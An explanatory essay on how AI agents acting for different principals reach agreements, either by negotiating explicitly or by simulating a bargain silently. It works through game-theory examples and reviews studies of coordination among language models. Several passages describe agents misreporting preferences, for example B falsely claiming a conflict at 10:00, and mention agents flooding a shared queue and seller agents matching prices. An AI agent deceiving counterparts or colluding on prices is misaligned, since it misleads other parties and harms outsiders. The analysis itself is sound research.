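# Explicit negotiation and simulated agreement between AI agents that can communicate

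## Two ways for AI agents to reach an agreement

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment account. Agents with different principals sometimes have to settle a matter that affects both sides, such as a price, a delivery date or the time of a meeting. They can do this in two ways. They can negotiate explicitly, exchanging messages in which they make, refuse and accept offers. Or each agent can privately work out what the parties would agree to if they bargained, and then do its part without sending any messages. The result is a simulated agreement, because neither side has made or accepted an offer. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) proposed this silent reasoning as an account of how people coordinate.

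The theory assumes that the parties send no messages. This is realistic enough for two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, but software agents can usually write to each other whenever they like. Whether they should depends largely on what each agent knows and what it would gain by misleading the other.

### The meeting example

Arranging a meeting is an old test case. In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) expected people's private agents to set up meetings with one another, and asked how such agents would cooperate, compete and negotiate. Suppose agents A and B must schedule a meeting for their principals, and three slots are open. The numbers below give each principal's gain from each slot compared with not meeting.

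| Slot | A's gain | B's gain | Product | B's gain with a hidden conflict | Product with the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 10:00 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 14 |
| 11:00 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. Here that is a morning without the meeting, which counts as zero for both parties. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on training small language models to negotiate, scores a meeting by the principal's value for the slot, rescaled so that the best slot earns 1 and the worst earns 0. It also gives 0 when the agents reach no agreement. On that scale, A would score the same for 11:00 as for no meeting, although its principal gains 3 from going. An agent that learned only from this score would have no reason to prefer the worst slot to no agreement.

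The surplus is the total gain from an agreement, compared with the outside options. For the meeting, it is 12 at 9:00, 13 at 10:00 and 12 at 11:00. In a sale, the surplus is the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will take, and the price determines how they split it. The agents scheduling the meeting also split a surplus, but they can do so only by changing the time. A prefers 9:00 and B prefers 11:00, but both would rather meet at any of the three times than not meet.

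Suppose now that the agents exchange no messages. Each enters one slot in its principal's calendar, and the meeting takes place only if the two entries match. Such situations are usually analysed with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both agents have entered 9:00, B's principal gets only 2, but if B alone switched to 11:00, everyone would get nothing. The same reasoning holds at 10:00 and 11:00, so all three matching pairs are equilibria, and the concept provides no basis for choosing among them. Misyak and Chater count allowing too many outcomes as one of the concept's two main defects as a theory of how people interact. The other is that it excludes some good outcomes.

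The Nash bargaining solution, a separate idea of John Nash's, does pick one slot. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. The products here are 20, 42 and 27, so the solution is 10:00. Multiplying favours outcomes in which both sides do reasonably well, since a gain near zero for either party drags the product down. In *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (1994), Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the rule as a common approach to choosing meeting times and grant that it divides the convenience fairly evenly. They still prefer to maximise the sum, even if that means giving two users 0 and 11 rather than 5 each. In this example, both rules choose 10:00.

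Each agent can therefore work out 10:00 without exchanging messages. A multiplies the gains, sees that B can do the same, and enters 10:00. B reasons the same way. For this to work, both agents must know all six numbers, each must be confident that the other knows them, and both must apply the same rule or rules that happen to give the same result.

### A conflict that only B can see

Now suppose B's principal has another commitment at 10:00 that could be moved, but only with some inconvenience, so the gain from meeting then falls from 6 to 2. A does not know this. It is private information, a fact that one party has and the other lacks. The product at 10:00 drops to 14, so 11:00, with a product of 27, becomes the bargaining solution.

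A cannot infer that. It still sees a product of 42 and enters 10:00. If B enters 11:00, the slot that the true numbers favour, the two principals miss each other and both get nothing, even though each agent has reasoned correctly from what it knew. A cleverer B would foresee A's mistake and enter 10:00 as well, which rescues the meeting but leaves B's principal with 2. The surplus is then 9, where 11:00 would have yielded 12. (The choice of rule has also begun to matter. With the conflict the sums are 12, 9 and 12, so an agent that added the gains would find 9:00 and 11:00 tied.)

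B could correct A with one message saying that 10:00 has become inconvenient and is now worth only 2. A would then multiply the values again, and both agents would go to 11:00, where B's principal gains 9. A's principal gets 3 at 11:00, less than the 7 she would have had if B had turned up at 10:00 without objecting. But the message protects her from a missed meeting, and if the agents deal with each other often, she will presumably want B to take her hidden conflicts into account too.

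However, B would also gain by sending the same message if it were false. Without a conflict, B's principal gets 6 from meeting at 10:00. If A believes a false report of a conflict, the meeting moves to 11:00 and B's principal gets 9, while A's principal drops from 7 to 3 and the total surplus falls from 13 to 12. An agent that cares only about its own principal's gain therefore has a reason to report a conflict whether or not one exists. If A expects B to behave this way, the report gives A no reason to move the meeting.

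The same can happen without language models and under rules other than Nash's product. Ephrati and colleagues describe undervaluing a time slot, or blocking it, as the prototypical deception in meeting scheduling. In their example, three users rate morning, midday and evening, and the system uses the authors' own rule of adding up the ratings and booking the slot with the highest total. The totals are 7, 8 and 5, so midday wins. The third user values morning at 7 and midday at 4. If he declares that midday is worth nothing to him, he lowers midday's total to 4, and the system books the morning.

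Their paper compares the general situation to the game of chicken, in which each party wants to be the inflexible one and counts on the other to give way. A and B are in the same position. If A alone insists that only 9:00 is possible, its principal gets 10 instead of 7. If B alone insists on 11:00, its principal gets 9 instead of 6. If both insist, no slot is left and both principals get zero, which is worse than what they would have got if the agents had multiplied without communicating.

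### Talking, telling the truth and being bound

Discussions of agents that "can communicate" often confuse three questions: whether the agents can exchange messages, whether they have an incentive to make the messages true, and whether anything binds them to what they said. The hidden conflict is a case where the first two differ, because A and B can exchange messages perfectly well but this does not make B honest.

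If the principals cared only about ending up in the same room, B would have no reason to name the wrong one. Where their interests differ, the rules of the system may be able to give B an incentive to name the right one. Ephrati and colleagues use the Clarke tax for this purpose, charging each user convenience points for whatever loss his declaration causes the others.

If the system ignored B, it would choose 9:00, which is worth 10 to A. B's honest declaration moves the choice to 10:00, which is worth 7 to A, so B pays the difference of 3 and keeps 6 − 3 = 3. If B instead pretends that 10:00 is worth only 2, the totals for 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 become 12, 9 and 12. If the system breaks the tie in favour of 11:00, A gets 3 instead of 10, so B pays 7 and keeps 9 − 7 = 2. If it breaks the tie in favour of 9:00, B pays nothing and again has 2, one less than it would have had by being honest.

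The fix is elegant, but the paper limits it to "closed systems", such as a business that hands out the points, collects the tax and can require people to attend. Agents acting for two strangers have no such administrator unless somebody sets one up.

Whether an agreement is binding is separate from whether the agents reached it honestly. Suppose that B has no conflict and both agents honestly agree to meet at 10:00. A client then offers B's principal something worth 8 in the same hour, while keeping the appointment yields 6. Nothing in the exchange stops B from cancelling. Conversely, a shared calendar that locks its entries would hold both parties to an 11:00 meeting even if B had obtained it through a false report.

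Unless such a surprise occurs, an agreement on a meeting time more or less enforces itself, because once A is going at ten o'clock, B does best by going then too. Many agreements lack this property. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Misyak and Chater use, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Even if the players talk at length and promise in good faith to cooperate, each would still do better by breaking the promise, because talking does not change the payoffs. Misyak and Chater call this kind of bargain unenforceable.

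*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a scheduling task that separates talking from committing. Five agents, each with a private calendar of sixteen slots, have to schedule a series of meetings with three participants apiece. Each round begins with cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that can be sent without penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Each participant then submits its own calendar changes independently, and the meeting counts only if all three have put it in the same slot without disrupting earlier appointments.

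Although a workable schedule always existed, the seven models tested scheduled only 77 to 93 percent of their meetings, depending on the model and on whether all errands were equally inconvenient to move. The number of messages did not predict how close the agents came to the least inconvenient schedule. Some agents protected their principals' privacy by not saying how inconvenient a change would be, so the others lacked the information they needed to share the inconvenience fairly. These agents had much less reason to deceive than B has, which suggests that an open channel is not enough even among parties who mostly want the same thing.

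### Why the choice is now a practical one

Agents already do this kind of work for people. In December 2025, the agents of 69 Anthropic employees made 186 deals over real belongings, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). According to BetaNews' *Google-backed Meet-Ting wants AI to fully manage your calendar*, the London company Meet-Ting had signed up several thousand users by January 2026 for an agent that arranges meetings by email and text. The company intends the agent to coordinate with other agents as well as with people. The French technology site Clubic reports that personal agents in the United States haggle with customer-service departments over their users' bills.

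The meeting example assumes that A knows its own principal's numbers, but these deployments show that an agent may not. In September 2026, agents in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) traded books for employees after chatting with each person for about five minutes. From that chat, the agents correctly predicted which of two books their principal preferred in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because they traded badly. An agent that simulates an agreement from such estimates may be wrong about its own side before it considers the other. Explicit negotiation does not guarantee a good result for the principal either. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents that arrange meetings and purchases for a user, found that current models usually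 complete the task but frequently accept a worse meeting time than they could have had.

Developers have started to consider what rules such agents should follow. In October 2026 NDTV Profit, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that Anthropic was examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, and was consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. The report relies on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it shows what the company is exploring, not what it has decided. Open questions include how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation, and how it should judge the reliability of other AI systems without growing ever more suspicious of them.

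Another idea is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, compares it to a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative may act only within the terms of the appointment. Little law or policy currently supports such a document. Anthropic wrote in April that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

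In the meeting example, each of these proposals addresses a different part of the problem. Checking with the user would give B accurate numbers for its own side. A signed mandate would let A confirm that B has the authority to accept 11:00, and might help to hold B's principal to that agreement afterwards. A still could not use the mandate to check whether the conflict at 10:00 is real unless the user had included her diary in it, and then A would have to trust that the diary was accurate.

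## How an agent works out what the parties would agree to

If agent A has to fill in a calendar without sending messages, it might try to predict agent B's entry and match it. But B is doing the same thing, so A's prediction depends on what B predicts about A, which depends on what A predicts about B, and so on without end. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, argue that stopping after two or three rounds does not help. A would then need a rule of thumb for its first guess, and if it had a reliable one, it could have used that from the start.

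In virtual bargaining, each agent asks what they would agree to if they could talk it over, instead of predicting what the other will do. Agent A no longer has to model B's model of A. Both agents work on the same problem using the information they share, and if the answer is obvious enough, each can act on it.

### From a list of plans to a bargain

Chater and colleagues illustrate the idea with a restaurant table by the sea. One chair faces the water, the chair opposite has no view, and the two side chairs have a partial view. Two diners, A and B, have to sit opposite each other. A diner who reasons as a virtual bargainer starts by listing the joint plans, which give each person a part to play. There are three: A gets the view and B gets none, B gets the view and A gets none, or both take side chairs.

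The diner then estimates what each plan is worth to each person compared with having no agreement, which here means an awkward scramble for the chairs. Suppose the full view is worth 9, a partial view 5 and no view 1. Multiplying the two gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution, gives 9, 9 and 25, so the bargain is the side chairs. (Adding them gives 10 every time and settles nothing.)

Before sitting down, the diner has to check that the other person would arrive at the same plan. Chater and colleagues suggest taking the view of a disinterested third party who knows everything the diners openly share and nothing that only one of them knows. If one plan would seem natural to that third party, each diner can take the chair it assigns. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) write in *Unwritten rules* that if no plan would seem natural, people often turn to real bargaining, though a nod or a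 glance may be enough.

Chater and colleagues use Nash's product because it is the best-known rule, but they accept that another theory of bargaining could take its place. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) distinguishes simulating a negotiation offer by offer from inferring its outcome directly. A software agent could simulate the negotiation by writing out an imaginary exchange, or infer the outcome by calculating it from its estimates of the gains.

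### A partner who might not comply

Nobody enforces a simulated agreement, so an agent must consider what happens if the other side departs from it. Misyak and Chater therefore rule some plans out before the bargaining starts. They call a plan feasible only if neither party can gain by departing from it at the other's expense. This excludes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who defects gains and the partner suffers.

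The test is looser than Nash's equilibrium because it allows a plan that a player could gain by breaking, as long as breaking it would hurt nobody else. Misyak and Chater invented a game to show the difference. Players can cooperate, defect or give up a point to lay a boobytrap. Two cooperators get 30 each and two defectors get 20 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 40, but one who defects against a boobytrap loses 100. If both lay boobytraps, each gets 29. Either could gain a point by switching to plain cooperation, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. But the switch wouldn't hurt the other player, so the plan is feasible, and it gives both players more than mutual defection.

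The players can do better still by laying the trap only occasionally. If your partner cooperates with probability *p* and lays the trap the rest of the time, you get 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average by defecting. This is less than the 30 you get from cooperating when *p* is below 13/14, so your partner can deter you by laying the trap slightly more often than one time in 14.

Misyak and Chater tested a very small group of 18 students, who played for money. The students defected 92.5 percent of the time in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but 8.9 percent of the time when the boobytrap was available. Mutual defection is the boobytrap game's only Nash equilibrium, yet it never occurred in 90 rounds. The students also laid traps about three times as often as deterrence required. Some of them may have liked the thought of punishing a defector, or may have chosen partly at random. Misyak and Chater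 described experiments that could separate these explanations from their own, but had not yet run them.

Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2017), in *Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition*, turn the same caution into a number. For any proposed agreement, a party works out two payoffs: what it gets if the other side complies, and what it gets if the other side instead does whatever is best for itself. The lower of the two is the party's worst payoff:

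*worst payoff = min (payoff if the other complies, payoff if the other responds selfishly)*

Under this definition, an agreement is feasible if neither party could raise its own worst payoff by changing only its own part. In the earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs run from 0 to 3, an agreement to cooperate gives each player a worst payoff of 0, because the other may defect. A player who switches to defection is guaranteed at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so the agreement to cooperate is not feasible.

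In the Traveler's Dilemma, by contrast, an agreement is worth having even with a partner one does not trust. Two players each name a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and then the player who named more gives $2 to the player who named less. Whenever the other player names more than $1, naming one dollar less than they do earns more than matching them, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $1. But if they agree on $100 and one of them cheats by naming $99, the honest player still gets $97. People in experiments often reach high payoffs in this game. Melkonyan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how firms might keep prices high without discussing them.

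When several agreements are feasible, the parties choose the one with the largest product of gains. A party's gain is now its worst payoff under the agreement minus its fallback, which is the lowest worst payoff it has in any feasible agreement. *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021), which extends the theory to dealings that unfold over time, gives an example with three feasible agreements. The worst payoffs are 2 and 2 in the first, 7 and 9 in the second, and 8 and 8 in the third. Both fallbacks are 2, so the products are 0, 35 and 36, and the parties choose the equal agreement with payoffs of 8 and 8.

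Each party doubts that the other will comply but never doubts itself. Melkonyan and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and compare it to real bargaining. The rule is also very pessimistic, because it counts only the worse of the two cases, however unlikely. An agent with good evidence that its partner is reliable could therefore turn down an agreement it should accept. In their later paper, Melkonyan and colleagues grant that the assumption may look excessive and leave a version with probabilities for future work.

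### One game and five answers

Virtual bargaining is easy to confuse with other ways of coordinating without communication, partly because they often lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices in the following game. The principals of agents A and B want to speak to each other today, but the agents cannot exchange messages before choosing what to do. Each agent can place a call, wait for one, join a shared audio line, or open a video room that appears in bold at the top of both calendars. Only four combinations of choices let the principals speak, and the rest are worth nothing to either of them.

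| Joint plan | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calls, B waits | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| B calls, A waits | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Both join the audio line | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Both open the video room | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose first that each agent predicts the other's move and picks its best response. If A thinks B is equally likely to take any of the four actions, A does best to wait, since waiting brings 10 if B calls. B reasons the same way about A and waits too, so nobody calls. If they reason one round further, each expects the other to wait, so both call and both lines are busy. After another round, both wait again.

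In team reasoning, each party works out what would be best for the pair. If that means the largest total, B should call. Misyak and Chater use the same two pairs of numbers, 10 and 1 against 5 and 5, to argue that real bargainers would not accept this, because the party left with 1 would refuse. They make an exception for parties that can redistribute the gains afterwards and fully trust each other to do so. Those parties should always take the largest total and share it. This exception could matter for agents with payment accounts.

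Someone looking for a focal point, an option that stands out, would open the video room. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most popular answer was Grand Central Station at midday. Misyak and colleagues note that focal points usually depend on how the options are labelled, whereas their formal theory uses only payoffs. They also note that focal points work best when interests conflict only a little.

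An agent could also ask what would happen if everyone acted as it does. If both call or both wait, the principals never speak, so everyone does best by joining the audio line, for a gain of 3 each. The agent could consider a rule that assigns different roles, such as "A calls and B waits", but it would then need another way to decide who gets which role.

A virtual bargainer multiplies the two principals' gains under each option and picks the option with the largest product, which here is for A to place the call. Both principals do better with this option than with the audio line or the video room, and B has no reason to refuse it.

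### What both sides have to know

The bargain in that game is easy to find because both agents can see the whole table, agree on how to use it and trust each other to act on the result. Virtual bargaining works when one bargain is clearly best and all parties know roughly what each stands to gain, agree on what makes a bargain good, and expect each other to comply.

The gains must be common knowledge, which means that each party must know the relevant facts, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on. Chater and colleagues return to the table by the sea and imagine two business rivals, a local and a visitor from the middle of a continent who has not seen the sea for years. Each has privately researched the other, so both know that the visitor has the better claim to the view. But neither knows what the other has found out, so the local would be surprised if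 the visitor rushed to the chair. The visitor can fix this by remarking, on the way to the table, how long it has been since he last saw the sea.

The same restriction applies in the meeting example, because a simulated agreement cannot take account of anything that only one side knows. Only B knows about its conflict at 10:00, so B has to leave it out of the simulation, which then yields the agreement the parties would reach if the conflict did not exist.

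Sometimes people's real preferences are not common knowledge. Chater and colleagues describe a party at which every student privately dislikes binge drinking but believes that the others expect it. Each simulates the group's agreement, concludes that everyone plans to drink heavily, and goes along. A frank discussion might reveal that they would all rather watch a film. But Chater and colleagues allow that the simulation could be accurate, because students in an actual discussion might say what they thought the others wanted to hear and still end up drinking heavily.

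A party also needs some reason to think that the other is bargaining at all. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) distinguishes interacting with people from acting upon them. You can get a lost delegate to the conference registration desk by agreeing on a plan with her, or by picking her up and carrying her there, which requires no common plan. Misyak and Chater make a similar point about a player whose moves depend on a coin toss. Because such a player cannot carry out its side of any bargain, they would expect people to lay boobytraps for it much less often. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program is likewise uncertain whether the program is bargaining, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models infer the agreements that people would infer.

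### Two cars and two equally good bargains

Even with perfect information, an agent can't work out which of two equally good bargains the parties would agree to. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two drivers who face each other and both want to turn right. They avoid a collision if one stops and the other goes, and it makes no difference which one stops. Each driver can work out that they would agree to one of these plans, but not which. Usually one driver slows down a little, which makes "you go, I stop" the more likely agreement, so the other driver goes.

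In two online experiments on how people settle on one plan, pairs played 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players decide whether to press a button that takes points from the partner. In the simpler experiment, if only one player presses, that player ends up with 7 points and the partner with 3. If neither presses, each gets 1, and if both press, each loses 1. The two good plans, in which only one player presses, have the same product, but each player would rather be the one who presses. Before every round, both players see the roll of a coloured die. In some versions, the die can show red or blue, the players' own colours, so the pair can let the player whose colour comes up press the button.

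In the first experiment, which 118 people completed, exactly one player pressed in 47.5 percent of pairs in the opening round, close to the 50 percent expected if each player had tossed a coin. By the last round the figure was 67.8 percent, so many pairs had reached some kind of understanding. The die helped, but players did not always follow it. They pressed about 72 percent of the time when it showed their own colour and 45 percent of the time when it showed their partner's. Some told the experimenters that they were unsure whether they were playing against a bot.

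Le Pargneux and colleagues also built an agreement model, in which a player keeps a tally of when the partner has pressed, separately for each colour and for odd and even rounds, and uses it to work out whose turn it is. The model predicted 67 percent of choices in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second, compared with 62 and 60 percent for a simple learner that repeats rewarded choices. The evidence from the first experiment is mixed, because on the stricter of two measures of fit, the simple learner was the best model for 30 people and the agreement model for 24. The agreement model did much better in the simpler second experiment.

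In that second experiment, which 126 people completed, 29 pairs followed complementary strategies for most of the game. Nine pairs went by the colours and nine took turns. The remaining 11 settled on a stable but unfair plan in which one player always pressed and the other never did, so one of them got 7 points and the other 3 each round.

These players had 30 rounds in which to learn from each other. Agents that meet only once do not, but a message as short as "you go first" could replace all those rounds. Agents that have dealt with each other before may be able to use precedent instead. Misyak and colleagues give the example of a singer and a support band who split the takings equally at their last gig and will both expect an equal split at the next. A precedent breaks ties reliably only if both sides remember it and each knows that the other does, so an agent that starts every task with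 no memory of earlier ones could not use one.

### Different ideas of a fair bargain

Suppose B's gain from placing the call in the earlier game rises from 1 to 3. The product of the gains for that plan is now 30, more than the 25 for A placing the call, so under Nash's rule B should call. An agent that prefers equal gains would still have A call. If A uses Nash's rule and B prefers equal gains, each waits for the other to call, and their principals never speak even though the agents agree about every number in the table.

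Power makes such disagreements more likely. In virtual bargaining, a stronger party does better in the simulation for the same reasons it would do better in a real negotiation. Chater and colleagues expect a chief executive to take the chair with the view and a new employee to take the one without, without either speaking. Misyak and Chater suggest an experiment with three players. The first proposes how to split some money among all three, the second sets a minimum payment for both herself and the third, and the third waits. If people cared only about fairness, all three shares should be equal, but a virtual bargainer might give the second player more than the third.

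An agent that works out what the parties would agree to may reach a different answer from one that works out what would be fair. An agent for a large retailer and an agent for one of its customers could have the same facts about a disputed refund and still disagree about whether the retailer's stronger position should count.

### Simulating in one's own favour

Each agent might also imagine a negotiation that its own principal wins. Chater and colleagues say that self-serving bias can make a simulation go wrong, as can projecting one's own interests onto the other side or assuming that others know what one knows. In their example, a neighbour tends a garden in return for a bottle of wine each week, and carries on while the owner is away for a fortnight. The neighbour may then expect two bottles, while the owner, who thinks of the wine as a token of appreciation, brings one. Both could sincerely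 believe they are following the agreement.

The harm from a biased simulation depends on whether the two agents' choices have to match. If A convinces itself that the natural meeting time is 9:00 and B settles on 11:00, they don't meet, so both have a reason to correct their bias. But if A holds a deposit and decides alone how much of it to return, A loses nothing from a biased simulation. The bias moves money from B's principal to A's, and A may not realize it has been unfair.

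Research on real negotiation has measured this bias, though the papers on virtual bargaining do not. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave people the same file on a lawsuit and assigned them to argue for the plaintiff or the defendant. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted a higher award from the judge than those on the defendant's side, and they also thought a higher settlement was fair. When people learned their role only after reading the file, the gap was smaller and more pairs reached a settlement.

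That result suggests having an agent estimate the bargain from a description that does not reveal which side the agent represents. This might reduce the bias, but only to the extent that the description is neutral, and it may not be, because an agent usually learns about a dispute from its own principal.

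## Whether language models infer the same agreement

Simulating a bargain helps two agents only if they both arrive at the same one. Researchers have mostly tested language models on a simpler task, in which two players each pick an item from a list and score only if their picks match. Some items stand out more than others, but none is fairer. Virtual bargaining is harder because the agents have to choose the same division, and it has to be one that both sides would accept, often without knowing exactly what the other side stands to gain.

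### Matching on an option that stands out

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a study published in 2010. Each city had its own set of 14 questions. One Nottingham question offers a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, all worth the same number of points.

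The questions come with three instructions. Under "pick", the player chooses an option and earns its points. Under "guess", the player has to name the option a partner has chosen. Under "coordinate", both players earn the points if they choose the same option, and nothing otherwise. Players who match under "pick" do so out of shared habit, so any increase in matches under "coordinate" shows how much they gain by trying to match.

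The coordination index is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

*coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)*

Suppose ten agents answer the question above. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4. Aharon and colleagues then multiply the index by the number of options, which is five, to get 2.0. On this normalised scale, random choice scores 1 on average and perfect agreement scores 5.

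The table gives the average normalised scores for people, for three Llama models from Meta and for two Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
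| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match well, but they improve little when asked to coordinate. When the instruction changes from "pick" to "coordinate", people in Nottingham improve by 0.98, the Llama models by 0.29 and the Qwen models by 0.15. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, which are a weaker basis for a simulated agreement than reasoning about a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, whose habits differ more, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

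Some of the failures were cultural. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Aharon and colleagues then used a "culture" prompt to tell the model that it was from Nottingham and its partner was a human from Nottingham. The score on this question rose to 4.74, close to the maximum, and across both question sets the pooled models matched or beat the people. But the ordinary prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the new prompt changed the partner as well as drawing attention to culture.

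Models can also score highly without choosing what people would choose. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. Models that had been advised to choose the odd one out mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. The two groups scored almost the same, 2.88 and 2.86, but a person and a model would often have chosen different answers. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the "coordinate" score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49. Two agents could likewise agree on a bargain that neither principal would have expected.

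Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Both are good reasons, but a partner may well find a different one and choose another year.

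### Why sameness helps and hurts

Two copies of a model that answer the same prompt without any randomness give identical answers, so they always match and can never differ. Models from one family share much of their training and design, which makes their answers less varied, and Aharon and colleagues found that they coordinate better than mixed groups. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured both sides of this. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a month and so on, and rewarded some of them for matching a partner and others for differing from one. These are the percentages of pairs that gave the same answer:

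| Reward | People | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14 | 58 | 37 |
| For matching | 31 | 72 | 53 |
| For differing | 4 | 27 | 9 |

The models responded to the reward. They rarely named the number 1 when any number would do, but did so 79 percent of the time when they had to match. When they had to differ, they chose something obscure, but often the same obscure thing. Two models drawing letters of the alphabet at random would clash only one time in 26. Raising the randomness of the models' output reduced clashes but made matching harder. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

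Agents at work run into the same problem. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch with exactly the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that tried the queue 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Each agent's plan might have worked if the others had done something else. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model. (Conformity can also harm outsiders, as when Anthropic's seller agents matched prices to the penny without a private channel.)

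Many agreements require the parties to do different things, as when one driver stops and the other goes. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of a model that had to collect objects without exchanging messages. Some objects required every agent to choose them at once, and others required only one agent. Agents that tried to predict their partner's choice were right more than 90 percent of the time when they had to choose the same object, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to divide the objects. A copy that predicts its partner repeats its own reasoning, and if both copies then react to the prediction in the same way, they choose the same object again. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help by itself, because the labels didn't assign objects to either agent.

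Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part its label indicated. This raised the success rate from 71.1 percent with prediction to 99.6 percent. Like virtual bargainers, these agents settled on a joint plan first. But they shared a goal, so any workable division would do, and none of them had a reason to want a different part.

Newer models may be better at taking different roles. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of 13 models play single rounds of standard games without messages. They scored each pair's joint payoff from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium. In games that reward different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5, while the two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had strongly positive scores. In the "battle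 of the sexes", both players want to match but prefer different options, as in A and B's choice between 9:00 and 11:00. GPT-5.6 Luna achieved only about half of the possible improvement over the equilibrium in this game. The score measures only the joint payoff, so it would not show whether one side always got its preferred option.

### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict, using data that Mizrahi and colleagues had collected from students in 2020. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to blue or to orange. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both players lose 20 percent of its value.

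On one board, blue's square is near the left edge and orange's is at the right edge, and the disks are worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2. If both players assign each disk to the nearer square, blue gets two of the 3s and orange gets the rest, so each has 6. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. There are 32 ways to divide the five disks, and six of them give the players 6 each. These six are equally good under Nash's rule, so the players cannot choose among them from the payoffs alone, but they can use the positions of the disks to choose one.

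Aharon and colleagues paired different strategies for blue with the recorded choices of human orange players. The totals across the games were:

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Assigns disks to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

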